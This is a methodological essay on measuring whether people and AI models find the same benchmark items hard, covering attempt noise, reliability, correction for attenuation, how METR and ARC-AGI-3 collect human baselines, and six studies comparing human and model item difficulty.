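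On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-5's reliability was 0.63. If GPT-4o and GPT-5 found exactly the same questions hard there, the attenuation formula gives an average correlation between single attempts of only √(0.30 × 0.63), or 0.44. On FRAMES, the same calculation for the two models with web search gives 0.60. A more accurate model isn't necessarily more reliable in this sense. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on FRAMES, 77%, but the lowest reliability, partly because its success rates varied less from question to question.

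Estimating reliability takes many attempts. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, the estimate was 0.43 from two attempts and fell steadily to 0.30 at 64. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula treats variation in the questions' average scores as real differences between questions, but averaging two attempts removes only half of the variance due to attempt noise.

Wang's results suggest that such values are typical. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang offers the rule of thumb that the variance of the difference between two models' single answers is about the same as the variance of one model's answers. For models of equal accuracy, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − *r*) times the variance of one model's answers, so the rule implies a correlation *r* across items of about 0.5. Wang also found that when a model's overall accuracy is *p*, a beta distribution with parameters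 *p* and 1 − *p* describes well how its true success rates vary across questions. This distribution implies a reliability of exactly 0.5, so two models with the same true success rate on every question would correlate at 0.5, the same as the typical pair.

Most models do not necessarily have the same true success rates. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, Wang compared answers at two settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices. The total noise was nearly the same at both settings, but most of it came from variation across repeated attempts at 0.8 and from real differences between the models on particular questions at 0.2. A correlation of about 0.5 from single attempts can therefore come from models that agree on which items are hard but answer erratically, or from steadier models that disagree.

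### Noise in correlations across models

Reliability for a correlation across items concerns differences between items, while reliability for a correlation across models concerns differences between models on the same item, which are often small. Suppose half the models have a 40% chance of solving an item and the other half have a 60% chance. The variance between the models' true chances is 0.01 and the total variance of single attempts is 0.25, so one attempt has a reliability of 0.04. With one attempt per item, two such items that rank the models in the same order would correlate at only 0.04. Each model would need 96 attempts at each item for the correlation to reach 0.8.

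*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, with different configurations of an agent in place of models, and calculates how many runs each task needs to reach a reliability of 0.8. Averaging over items also raises reliability. If 50 items each have a reliability of 0.04 and measure the same thing, their average has a reliability of 0.68, so correlations between scores on two sets of items are usually much more informative than correlations between two single items.

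A set of benchmark items has to be large enough to rank the models. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used results from 366 models on one benchmark and 470 on three others to check whether subsets of 10 to 1,000 items put each pair of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They required the same order at least 80% of the time. With 10 items, no selection method achieved this for models less than 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, or less than 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard. Choosing 10 items at random from MMLU worked only for models about 20 points apart. Separating models that differed by 2 points often took around 250 items, and with that many, random selection did about as well as the specialised methods.

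The study also shows why a high correlation between rankings can be poor evidence that a small test works. The best set of 10 items from BIG-Bench Hard had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full benchmark, while the same method reached only 0.43 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Yet both small tests could distinguish models about 6 points apart. A wide range of scores makes the overall order easier to get right, and the models' scores ran from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA. When Yauney and colleagues kept only 32 models, all with 8 billion parameters, most scores on MMLU-Pro lay between 27% and 40%. About half of the pairs of models were then too close for a 25-item test to rank reliably.

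### Unequal accuracy

Unequal accuracy limits the Pearson correlation between right-or-wrong records, just as it limits kappa, even with unlimited items and no attempt noise. Suppose one model solves 90 of 100 items and another solves 30, all of them among the 90. The successes are perfectly nested, which is what we'd expect if both models found the same items hard. For two records with accuracies *p* and *q*, the correlation is:

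r = (share both solve − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here the fraction of items that both models solve is 0.30, against 0.27 expected by chance, so the correlation is 0.03 / 0.137, or about 0.22. That is the highest correlation possible with these success rates, and the lowest is −0.51. Kappa is only 0.09. Perfect nesting gives just three more jointly solved items per 100 than no relation at all, so a few lucky guesses would hide the difference.

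Klein and colleagues suggest choosing tasks on which test-takers are right about 75% of the time, and at most 90%. They also make a stricter recommendation, that the people in the comparison should be right on half of the items. In their simulation, kappa then equals the share of answers that the model copies from people, whatever the model's own accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but unequal accuracy still limits it.

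### Floors and ceilings

A record contains little information about difficulty when the success rate is close to 0 or 1. For example, a model that solves 98 of 100 items has only two failures to compare with people's. Klein and colleagues found that kappa is also too low on average in small samples near these limits, because some samples contain no failures or no successes, which forces kappa to 0.

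Few attempts also leave a model's success rate on a single item uncertain. If a model solves an item in all ten attempts, the usual confidence interval for its success rate includes only 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, runs from 72% to 100%. Two items that the model solves in all ten attempts may therefore differ substantially in difficulty for that model.

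Items that both test-takers always fail or always solve have the opposite effect and raise the correlation. If two models each solve half of 50 items, with no relation between their successes, their correlation is 0. Adding 50 items that neither can solve raises it to 0.33, but the increase reflects only that some items are impossible for both. It is therefore worth recalculating a correlation without the items that everyone solves or everyone fails.

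### A narrow range of difficulty

A narrow range of difficulty lowers the correlation in two ways. The first is attempt noise, as in the Rasch examples. The table below shows how much repeated attempts help when two models again have identical true success rates, with half the items at the lower rate and half at the higher one.

| True success rates | Correlation, 1 attempt | Correlation, 8 attempts | Attempts needed for 0.8 |
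|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 96 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.25 | 0.73 | 12 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 | 0.93 | 3 |

The second way remains even with unlimited attempts, if the true correlation is below 1. Suppose people's and a model's true success rates correlate at *r* over a wide range of items, and a researcher keeps only items in a narrower range of human success rates. If *u* is the standard deviation of the human rates after the selection divided by the one before, the new correlation is:

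ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter all along it, halving the standard deviation of item difficulty lowers a correlation of 0.8 to 0.55. People and the model agree as well as before on any given item, but the items differ less in difficulty, so the same scatter makes up a larger share of the variation. Correlations from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless both report how widely their items vary in difficulty.

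### Families of items and the largest of many correlations

Fisher's formula assumes that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain families of related items, such as several questions about one text or several versions of one puzzle. Suppose the 18 items in the first example were three versions of each of six problems. If all the versions of a problem behaved alike, the study would effectively have six items, and the interval around 0.526 would run from −0.50 to 0.94.

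The versions in a family usually resemble one another only partly. If two test-takers' results are unrelated to each other, but results on items from the same family correlate at *a* for one test-taker and *b* for the other, then families of size *m* multiply the variance of the correlation between the test-takers by about 1 + (m − 1)ab. With families of three and within-family correlations of 0.5, the variance is multiplied by 1.5, so 18 items give about as precise a correlation as 12 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues simulated families for the simpler problem of estimating one model's average score. In small samples, the standard correction for related questions still gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the families gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

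Researchers can also be misled by chance if they calculate many correlations and report the most striking. Ten models form 45 pairs. Even if no pair were related, about two of the 45 correlations across 18 items would be above 0.47 or below −0.47, and the largest would typically be about 0.5. The analogy correlation of 0.526 would therefore be unremarkable as the largest of 45, though it would be fairly good evidence of some relation if the researchers had chosen that pair in advance. They could require a correlation of about 0.7 to keep the chance of any false alarm among the 45 pairs below 5%. A better test is to select the pair on one set of items and calculate its correlation on new ones.

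### Five people and 37 questions

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) works out how much each kind of sampling contributed to the uncertainty in a comparison between models and people. The study adapted a detective board game into 11 cases with 37 questions. Players read the clues one location at a time and answered the questions again after each location, and an automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 3. Five computer science students played every case, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each completed the full set five times.

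GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 on average and the students 1.43. If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4.1 was at the 53rd percentile of people and GPT-5, which scored 2.10, was at the 98th. Leelawat and Griffin then used the bootstrap to resample the people, the questions and the runs, separately and then together. The table gives the 95% intervals for each model's percentile.

| What varies | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
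|---|---|---|
| People | 1 to 82 | 93 to 100 |
| Questions | 34 to 71 | 90 to 100 |
| Runs | 45 to 61 | 96 to 98 |
| All three | 0 to 91 | 86 to 100 |

The study gives good evidence that GPT-5 did better than most people like these students, but almost no evidence of where GPT-4.1 ranks among them. The largest source of uncertainty about GPT-4.1 was the choice of people, which more runs could not have reduced. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they come from resampling only five people.

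Leelawat and Griffin also looked for question features that put the models at a disadvantage. Of the 12 effects they estimated, two differed clearly from zero. In both, the model did worse on longer cases compared with people, one for GPT-5 and the other for GPT-4.1. These results support each other less than they appear to, because both use the scores of the same five students. Length is also a property of the case, so both estimates rest on only 11 cases. The finding is worth testing on new cases but is too uncertain to count as a known difference between people and models.

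### Repeating runs and comparing a model with itself

The most direct remedy is to run each model several times on each item. If the total number of attempts is fixed, this means using fewer items. Mustahsan and colleagues show that when estimating an average score, it is best to add as many items as possible before repeating any. For a correlation, however, repetition also reduces attenuation. In the example with a reliability of 0.25, suppose each model gets 400 attempts. With 400 items tried once, the expected correlation is 0.25, which is 5 standard deviations above zero. With 133 items tried three times, it is 0.50, or 5.8 standard deviations. With 50 items tried eight times, it is 0.73 but only 5.1 standard deviations. Three attempts per item give the best chance of detecting the relation, although more would be needed to estimate its size without a correction.

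Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed is a poor substitute for making more attempts. The answers may come out the same every time, but Wang points out that the wording of the prompt and the way the software extracts an answer also add noise. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times might get the item right if someone rephrased the question.

Repeat runs also provide the right comparison for agreement between models. The correlation between two runs of one model estimates its reliability, so two models with the same true success rate on each item should correlate at about the geometric mean of their correlations with themselves. If model A's runs correlate at 0.6 and model B's at 0.5, a correlation of 0.55 between A and B is no evidence that their true success rates differ. There is no such formula for the overlap of solved items, but we can compare the overlap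 between the models with the overlap between two runs of one model. The runs need the same prompt, tools and time limits, or the model will look less consistent than it is.

### Resampling families and correcting for attenuation

To allow for related items, researchers can apply the bootstrap to whole families of items. They draw families at random with replacement, keep all the items and attempts in each, and recalculate the correlation. To draw conclusions about people or models in general, they need to resample those too. Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues suggest that the bootstrap works badly with only a few families, in which case the remedy is to collect more.

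Another way to correct for attenuation is to divide the observed correlation by √(reliability of A × reliability of B), which gives an estimate of the true correlation. Spearman used this correction in 1904 for his school subjects. In the example of the two identical models, it gives 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, which is the right answer.

The division also magnifies sampling error. If the observed correlation of 0.25 came from 18 items, Fisher's interval would be −0.25 to 0.64 before the correction and −0.98 to 2.57 after it. Since no true correlation can exceed 1, the corrected interval excludes almost no possible value. With 400 items, the corrected interval would be 0.62 to 1.36. With 18 items and eight attempts each, it would be 0.54 to 1.23, so reducing the noise with more attempts is much better than correcting for it afterwards. These intervals also treat the reliabilities as known. If a researcher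 estimates them from two attempts with the method that overestimated GPT-4o's reliability as 0.43 instead of 0.30, the corrected correlation will be too low.

Errors that the models share cause the opposite mistake, because the formula assumes that one model's chance errors are unrelated to the other's. Epoch AI, for example, found that its grader had marked correct answers to the same problem as wrong for GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. Such faults make models appear to fail together, which raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

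## How human baselines are measured

Human success rates contain the same two kinds of noise as a model's. They also depend on decisions researchers make before the test begins, and collecting more data won't average out the effects of those decisions. Researchers choose whom to test, how many people attempt each item, what to pay them, how long to allow, which tools and instructions to provide, and how to treat failed attempts. A correlation across items doesn't depend on the average score, but each of these choices can also change which items look hard.

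The time limit can change which of two items appears harder for people. Suppose everyone needs 20 minutes to solve item A, while half of people see the trick in item B within five minutes and the rest never do. With a ten-minute limit, the success rates are 0% for A and 50% for B. With a 30-minute limit, A rises to 100% and B stays at 50%.

### METR's procedure

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, timed people on about 170 tasks from three suites (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Of these, 97 are software tasks from HCAST that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. The other 66, called SWAA, are single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

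For the two longer suites, METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Of their 558 attempts, 286 (51%) succeeded. An appendix reports the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, so the success rate on HCAST may have been nearer 62%.

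The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* values) of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. METR uses the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others, and the geometric mean gives their times less weight. METR (2026) says that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. The choice of average can also change which of two tasks counts as longer. A second task that took two people 2.2 hours each would be longer than the first by geometric mean but shorter by ordinary average.

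METR had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the task lengths, partly from similar tasks and less formal trial runs. In RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so every task has a length of eight hours and the tasks can't be ranked by human time. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, and METR removed five of the original 71 because more than one person had failed them.

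### Who is tested

Kwa and colleagues also compared maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories, who already knew the code, with outside contractors on real issues from that repository. The contractors came from the same pool as the people who did the longer tasks. Both groups attempted four of the issues. METR's maintainers graded the solutions from 0 to 1, where 0.25 meant that a solution needed changes before they could accept it.

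| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (slight variant for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. For maintainers, issue 8 took four times as long as any other issue, but for contractors it took at most 1.6 times as long as any other. Contractors probably spent much of their time learning unfamiliar tools and code, which would add a large fixed amount of time to every issue and make the completion times more similar. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files. Four issues are too few to show how often the order changes between groups, but they show how large the difference in time can be.

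The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who knows the project. Which group is the better baseline depends on the study. People who are new to the code might be better for studying whether models and people share an ability, since maintainers rely partly on memories that no model has.

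### Pay, tools and instructions

METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Because contractors could move on to another task, they could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up on a hard task. This behavior lowers success rates most on tasks that look long or unpromising at the start, even if those tasks are not the hardest.

The rules on AI tools also differed. METR discarded HCAST attempts that used forbidden AI tools, but people working on RE-Bench could use AI. Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the RE-Bench participants' scores. AI use could also raise the correlation between human and model scores, because people with an AI assistant will tend to do well on the items the assistant does well on.

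Instructions affect human completion times most on short tasks. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A simple task with long instructions can therefore take people longer than a harder one with short instructions.

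### Whether failures count

METR excludes failed human attempts when it estimates task lengths. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the study, explained that a success shows that someone can do the task in that time, while a failure can have many causes. A person might fail because they had never used an essential tool, their computer setup broke, or they got bored.

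However, leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a hypothetical example in which one task takes people between 1 and 10 hours and another takes between 1 and 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times run from 1 to 8 hours on both tasks, and both get a length of about 4.0 hours. Without the cut-off, the lengths would be 4.8 and 38.5 hours. The success rates would still differ, at 78% and 7%. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say it is largest for long tasks, on which people often succeeded less than half the time.

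Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised a related objection. People who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand take a couple of minutes to do it, and those who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long. If difficulty is measured by how long successful people take, the two items would be rated equally hard, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to separate the length of a task from the expertise it requires. That is a reasonable aim, but METR's task lengths and human success rates therefore measure different kinds of difficulty, and a model's performance could correlate well with one and poorly with the other.

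METR summarises a model by its time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues calculated the same figure for their human participants. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, so one would expect a horizon of about eight hours, but because of their failures it came out at around 1.5 hours. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals.

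Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up. The task lengths may lower it further. In the example above, 93% of people fail the second task, and their failures would count against a four-hour task even though most of them would need far longer to finish it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this imperfect human data is still a better standard for models than a fixed success rate at every length. The argument is reasonable, because a 50% standard is higher than the success rate the professionals achieved on long tasks. But we can't tell from the human data how much of the shortfall came from ability and how much from pay.

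One compromise is survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that Rein also mentioned. It treats a failure after eight hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than eight hours. Suppose two people finish a task in one and two hours and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the successes is 1.4 hours. Including the third person at eight hours raises it to 2.5, and the true figure must be higher because that person would have needed more than eight. Someone who quits after ten minutes adds very little information. But the usual methods assume that people who quit would have needed no longer than those who kept going, which is doubtful when people quit because they are stuck. Rein thought METR would need more people per task to use failures well.

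### How many people per item

People differ so much in speed that one or two attempts measure a task's length only roughly. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Suppose one task truly takes an hour and another takes two. With one successful attempt at each, there is a 26% chance that the shorter task will appear longer. The chance falls to 14% with three attempts at each and 2% with ten.

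Researchers' estimates are noisier still, with 80% falling within a factor of four. Estimates can also be biased. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, includes annotators' estimates of how long each problem takes. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt some of them, four problems estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours. The estimates exaggerated the gap between easy and hard problems, at least for people who didn't know the code.

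The HCAST contributor reports that METR's data gave the easy version of their task a length of 18 hours and the hard version 10. Nobody had completed the task under METR's test conditions, so the estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the playtester but objects to the incentive. Leaving out all the estimated tasks barely changed the overall trend in AI progress, but errors that have little effect on a trend over several years can still make a comparison of individual items unreliable.

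This problem grows as models improve and researchers need longer tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, only five of the 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long had measured human times. Cost is one reason for the gap. One of the paper's authors replied to the HCAST contributor that METR had spent over $150,000 on human attempts.

### The noise ceiling

If people disagree about which items are hard, no model can agree closely with all of them. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by randomly splitting the people into two groups, calculating each group's success rate on every item, and correlating the two sets of rates across items. They usually repeat this for many random splits and average the results.

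We can try this with the ten people in the invented table, whose success rates on the six items were 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. One possible division is:

| Number who solved it | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five people | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other five people | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the halves is 0.58. Each half has only five people, so the full group of ten is more reliable. The formula for averaging repeated attempts gives a reliability of 2 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.58), or 0.74, for the full group. A model whose exact success rates matched those of the whole human population would correlate with these ten people at about √0.74, or 0.86. Model A's correlation with them was 0.97, which can exceed 0.86 by chance because there are only six items.

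A model with little noise of its own can exceed the correlation between halves of the human sample, so that correlation is not a strict maximum. But we need some such figure to tell whether a human-model correlation of 0.4 is low or high. If the halves correlate at 0.9, we would expect a perfectly human-like model to reach 0.97, so 0.4 is a poor match. If they correlate at 0.2, we would expect the same model to reach only 0.58, and 0.4 is more than two thirds of that. Noise in the model's own success rates lowers both expected values.

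The ceiling also depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 30 hours, METR's estimate of the noise in human times implies that the logarithms of two people's times would correlate at about 0.88. For tasks between one and four hours long, the correlation would be only 0.21. With few people per task, METR can therefore rank the tasks in its whole suite fairly well, but not tasks of similar length.

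A high ceiling doesn't show that researchers tested the right people. Two halves of METR's contractors might agree closely on which issues are hard because both had to learn the same unfamiliar code. If maintainers find different issues hard, researchers can detect that only by testing maintainers as well.

### ARC-AGI-3, where people had to solve every item

The ARC Prize Foundation included items in its benchmark only if people had solved them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark, which has 135 small puzzle games, called environments, each with several levels. Neither people nor models are told the rules or the goal. About ten members of the public tried each environment, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level on their first encounter with it. Otherwise, the developers studied recordings to see where players got stuck,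 then revised the environment or dropped it.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 people took part at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each environment they solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 407 participants for the previous version, and the pay was similar. ARC Prize gave people and models the same prompt and list of available actions, and told neither that the test was part of ARC-AGI.

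The rule supports the foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the environments, but it doesn't show that a typical person can. On the 25 public environments, which are easier than the private ones, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Everyone who tried r11l solved it, while only 2 of 14 people solved bp35. The rule is also fairly lenient, because an environment that only one person in ten can solve still has a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of ten people.

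The foundation selected items on human success, which helps remove broken or unclear ones. But removing the items that people find hardest also narrows the range of human difficulty, which tends to lower a human-model correlation. The selection also favours people, because the foundation set no matching requirement for models.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of the noise ceiling. The variance of the human success rates across the 25 environments is 0.038. With so few people per environment, chance alone would produce about 0.019, so the reliability is about 0.5. At that reliability, two halves of the panel would correlate at only about 0.34, and a perfectly human-like model would correlate with the whole panel at about 0.71. A human-model correlation of 0.4 would then be higher than the correlation between the two halves. The estimate is fragile, because leaving out one environment,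 r11l, lowers the reliability to about 0.25.

ARC-AGI-3's score also depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. The foundation first used the second-best player on each level as the standard, but switched to the median because a lucky early choice could determine the result. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it leaves out failures, as METR's standard does. For the last level of bp35, the median is based on two people.

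Test conditions can change the order of difficulty for models too. Eight of 11 people solved the environment cd82, while no leading model on the public leaderboard got past its first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. Under the original conditions, cd82 would have looked easy for people and nearly impossible for models.

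The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test setup. Once a model solves every level, its successes and failures can no longer be correlated with people's, but the number of actions it takes on each level still can.

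### What researchers report

Readers can account for these choices only if reports state them. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and found that 49 included a human baseline but only one stated a time limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI. Under the standard, developers who use a human baseline should describe the participants and how they recruited them, give human performance statistics, explain how the human test differed from the AI test, and say how they elicited participants' performance, which would include details such as pay and time. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard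 concerns the quality of reporting, so a report could meet it even with a weak baseline.

They also cite Wei and colleagues, whose 2025 review of human baselines includes a checklist, on the problem that developers claim scores "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. All three included some of the details STREAM recommends, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

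Researchers need more data to compare item difficulty than STREAM's summary checklist requires. An average human score would count as a performance statistic, but a single average can't be correlated with anything across items. For that, researchers need the number of people who tried each item and the number who solved it. To estimate a noise ceiling from split halves, they also need each person's result on each item.

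## Whether humans and models find the same items hard

With success rates for people and a model on the same items, researchers can check whether both struggle with the same ones. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with very different material. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) used exam questions, and *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used short stories from a psychology experiment. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used tasks designed for children. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) used obfuscated code (code rewritten to be hard to read). *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) used Dutch word puzzles, and Kang and colleagues used the image questions of HumanVQA.

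| Study | Items | People | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Säuberli and colleagues | 549 US school questions, 504 English reading questions | US students, learners of English | 18 | Pearson | 0.32 to 0.56 on the best subset, mostly weaker elsewhere |
| Inani and colleagues | 18 story analogies | Participants in an earlier study | 4 | Pearson | 0.526 for GPT-4o-mini, no other significant result |
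| Tan and colleagues | Six tasks, with dozens to hundreds of items each | 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 | 22 | Correlation with item easiness | Mostly positive but small within tasks |
| Le and colleagues | 20 functions in five versions | 50 students | 7 | Spearman | 0.30 to 0.47 for reasoning models, 0.02 to 0.10 for others |
| van Noord and Voors | 200 word puzzles | Three answers per puzzle | 25 | Model success by number of people correct | Models mostly did better where more people succeeded |
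| Kang and colleagues | 960 image questions | 4 to 9 per item and viewing condition | 20 | Kappa with the majority | About 0.4 at best, against 0.63 for a person |

### Exam questions and story analogies

Säuberli and colleagues took reading, history and economics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's national test of school students, and reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. For each question, they recorded the probability a model assigned to the correct option. They averaged this over four orders of the options so that a preference for one letter would not affect the measurement, then correlated the average with the share of students who answered correctly.

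Models and students agreed most on the easiest Cambridge questions, where all 18 models had correlations between 0.32 and 0.56 across 115 questions. Agreement was weaker on NAEP, and larger models did no better than small ones. A second analysis compared the models with the success rates that item response theory predicts for an average student. On some sets of fourth-grade history questions, the correlation was significantly negative, meaning models were more confident on the questions students found harder. But this analysis involved 450 correlations, some based on only eight questions, and about 22 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. History and economics questions also came with pictures more often than reading questions, and the models received only written descriptions of the pictures.

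Students and models differ more clearly in their wrong answers, and the models mostly don't share the students' particular mistakes. When one economics question asked for the most common measure of inflation, many students chose gross domestic product. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models, gave that option almost no probability. The baseline for comparison was an artificial test-taker that gives the correct answer the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the other options. Only a few very large models matched the students' answers significantly better than this baseline, and only on the easiest Cambridge questions.

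Inani and colleagues gave each model a story and asked which of two other stories was more analogous to it. The two candidates had the same characters and similar events, but only one had the same causes and effects as the original. Each model answered every item 100 times under each of two prompts, so there was little attempt noise. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people was 0.526, the value used in the earlier example of Fisher's interval. This estimate is still very uncertain because there were only 18 items.

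That correlation was also the only significant one of eight, which came from testing four models with two prompts each. Its p-value was 0.025, the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if there is no relation. Among eight independent correlations with no true relation, at least one would have a p-value that low about 18% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that the analogies people find hard are also hard even for GPT-4o-mini.

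### Tasks for children

Tan and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, mental rotation, matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of images) and theory of mind (working out what characters in a story believe or feel). Most children saw only items near their own level, so raw success rates would have been misleading. Fractions, for example, would have looked easier than they are because only older children attempted them. The researchers therefore used item response theory to estimate how difficult each item was for the children. They had every model attempt each item at least ten times.

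The first of two comparisons between children and models used average scores on the six tasks. Larger and more accurate models agreed better with the children. But even the commercial models agreed with the children less than two halves of the sample of children agreed with each other, because the models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mental rotation. Six tasks are also very few, since a correlation of 0.8 across six points would have a 95% Fisher interval from −0.03 to 0.98.

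Within each task, the correlations between item easiness for children and model accuracy were mostly positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. This is partly because different kinds of items were hard for children and models. In mathematics, children found multiplication and fractions hard, while models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children can count objects early on but need years of schooling to learn fractions, whereas a model's training text includes a great deal about fractions, but to count objects it must pick out each one in the image. In mental rotation, flat shapes were easier for children and solid shapes were easier for models.

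The mental rotation result deserves less weight. All the models performed at about chance on that task, so differences in their success rates between items were mostly luck.

### Obfuscated code

Le and colleagues reused the materials and human results of an earlier experiment, in which computer science students read a short Python or JavaScript function and predicted its output. Each function came in five versions: the original, one with uninformative names, one with misleading names, one with scrambled execution flow, and one that combined scrambling with renaming. The human percentages are consistent with a total of 600 answers, or about six for each version of each function.

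The four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 with the students. The three models not trained to do this, two of them specialised in code, had correlations of 0.02 to 0.10. If the type of model made no difference, all four reasoning models would have higher correlations than the other three only once in 35 times, so this is suggestive evidence that the type matters.

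The individual correlations are less certain than their p-values, all 0.003 or lower, suggest. The five versions of each function are related, so the study may effectively have as few as 20 items. With 20 items, correlations as large as 0.44 would be unsurprising even if there were no true relation, and only Phi-4-mini's, at 0.47, is larger. Phi-4-mini got just 106 of its 2,500 attempts right, 41 of them with a single prompt that included a worked example, so its correlation reflects only which functions it occasionally got right.

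### Word puzzles and image questions

The Dutch puzzles give three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession (lawyer) all lead to *advocaat*. Models generally did better on puzzles that more of the three people had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 95.3% of the puzzles that all three people got right and 72.5% of the 43 that all three missed.

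Those 43 puzzles aren't beyond human ability. The numbers of puzzles solved by none, one, two and all three people were 43, 47, 53 and 57. These are close to the 50 per group we would expect if the puzzles' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In that case, about one Dutch speaker in five would solve the average puzzle that all three missed. Some of the failures also reflect giving up, since 47 of the 79 answers that van Noord and Voors initially marked wrong for one of their participants were blank.

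Puzzles with more common answer words tended to be easier for both people and models. The word's frequency in Dutch news correlated at 0.45 with average model accuracy and at 0.34 with human success. This could produce a positive human-model correlation even if people and models search for the word in different ways.

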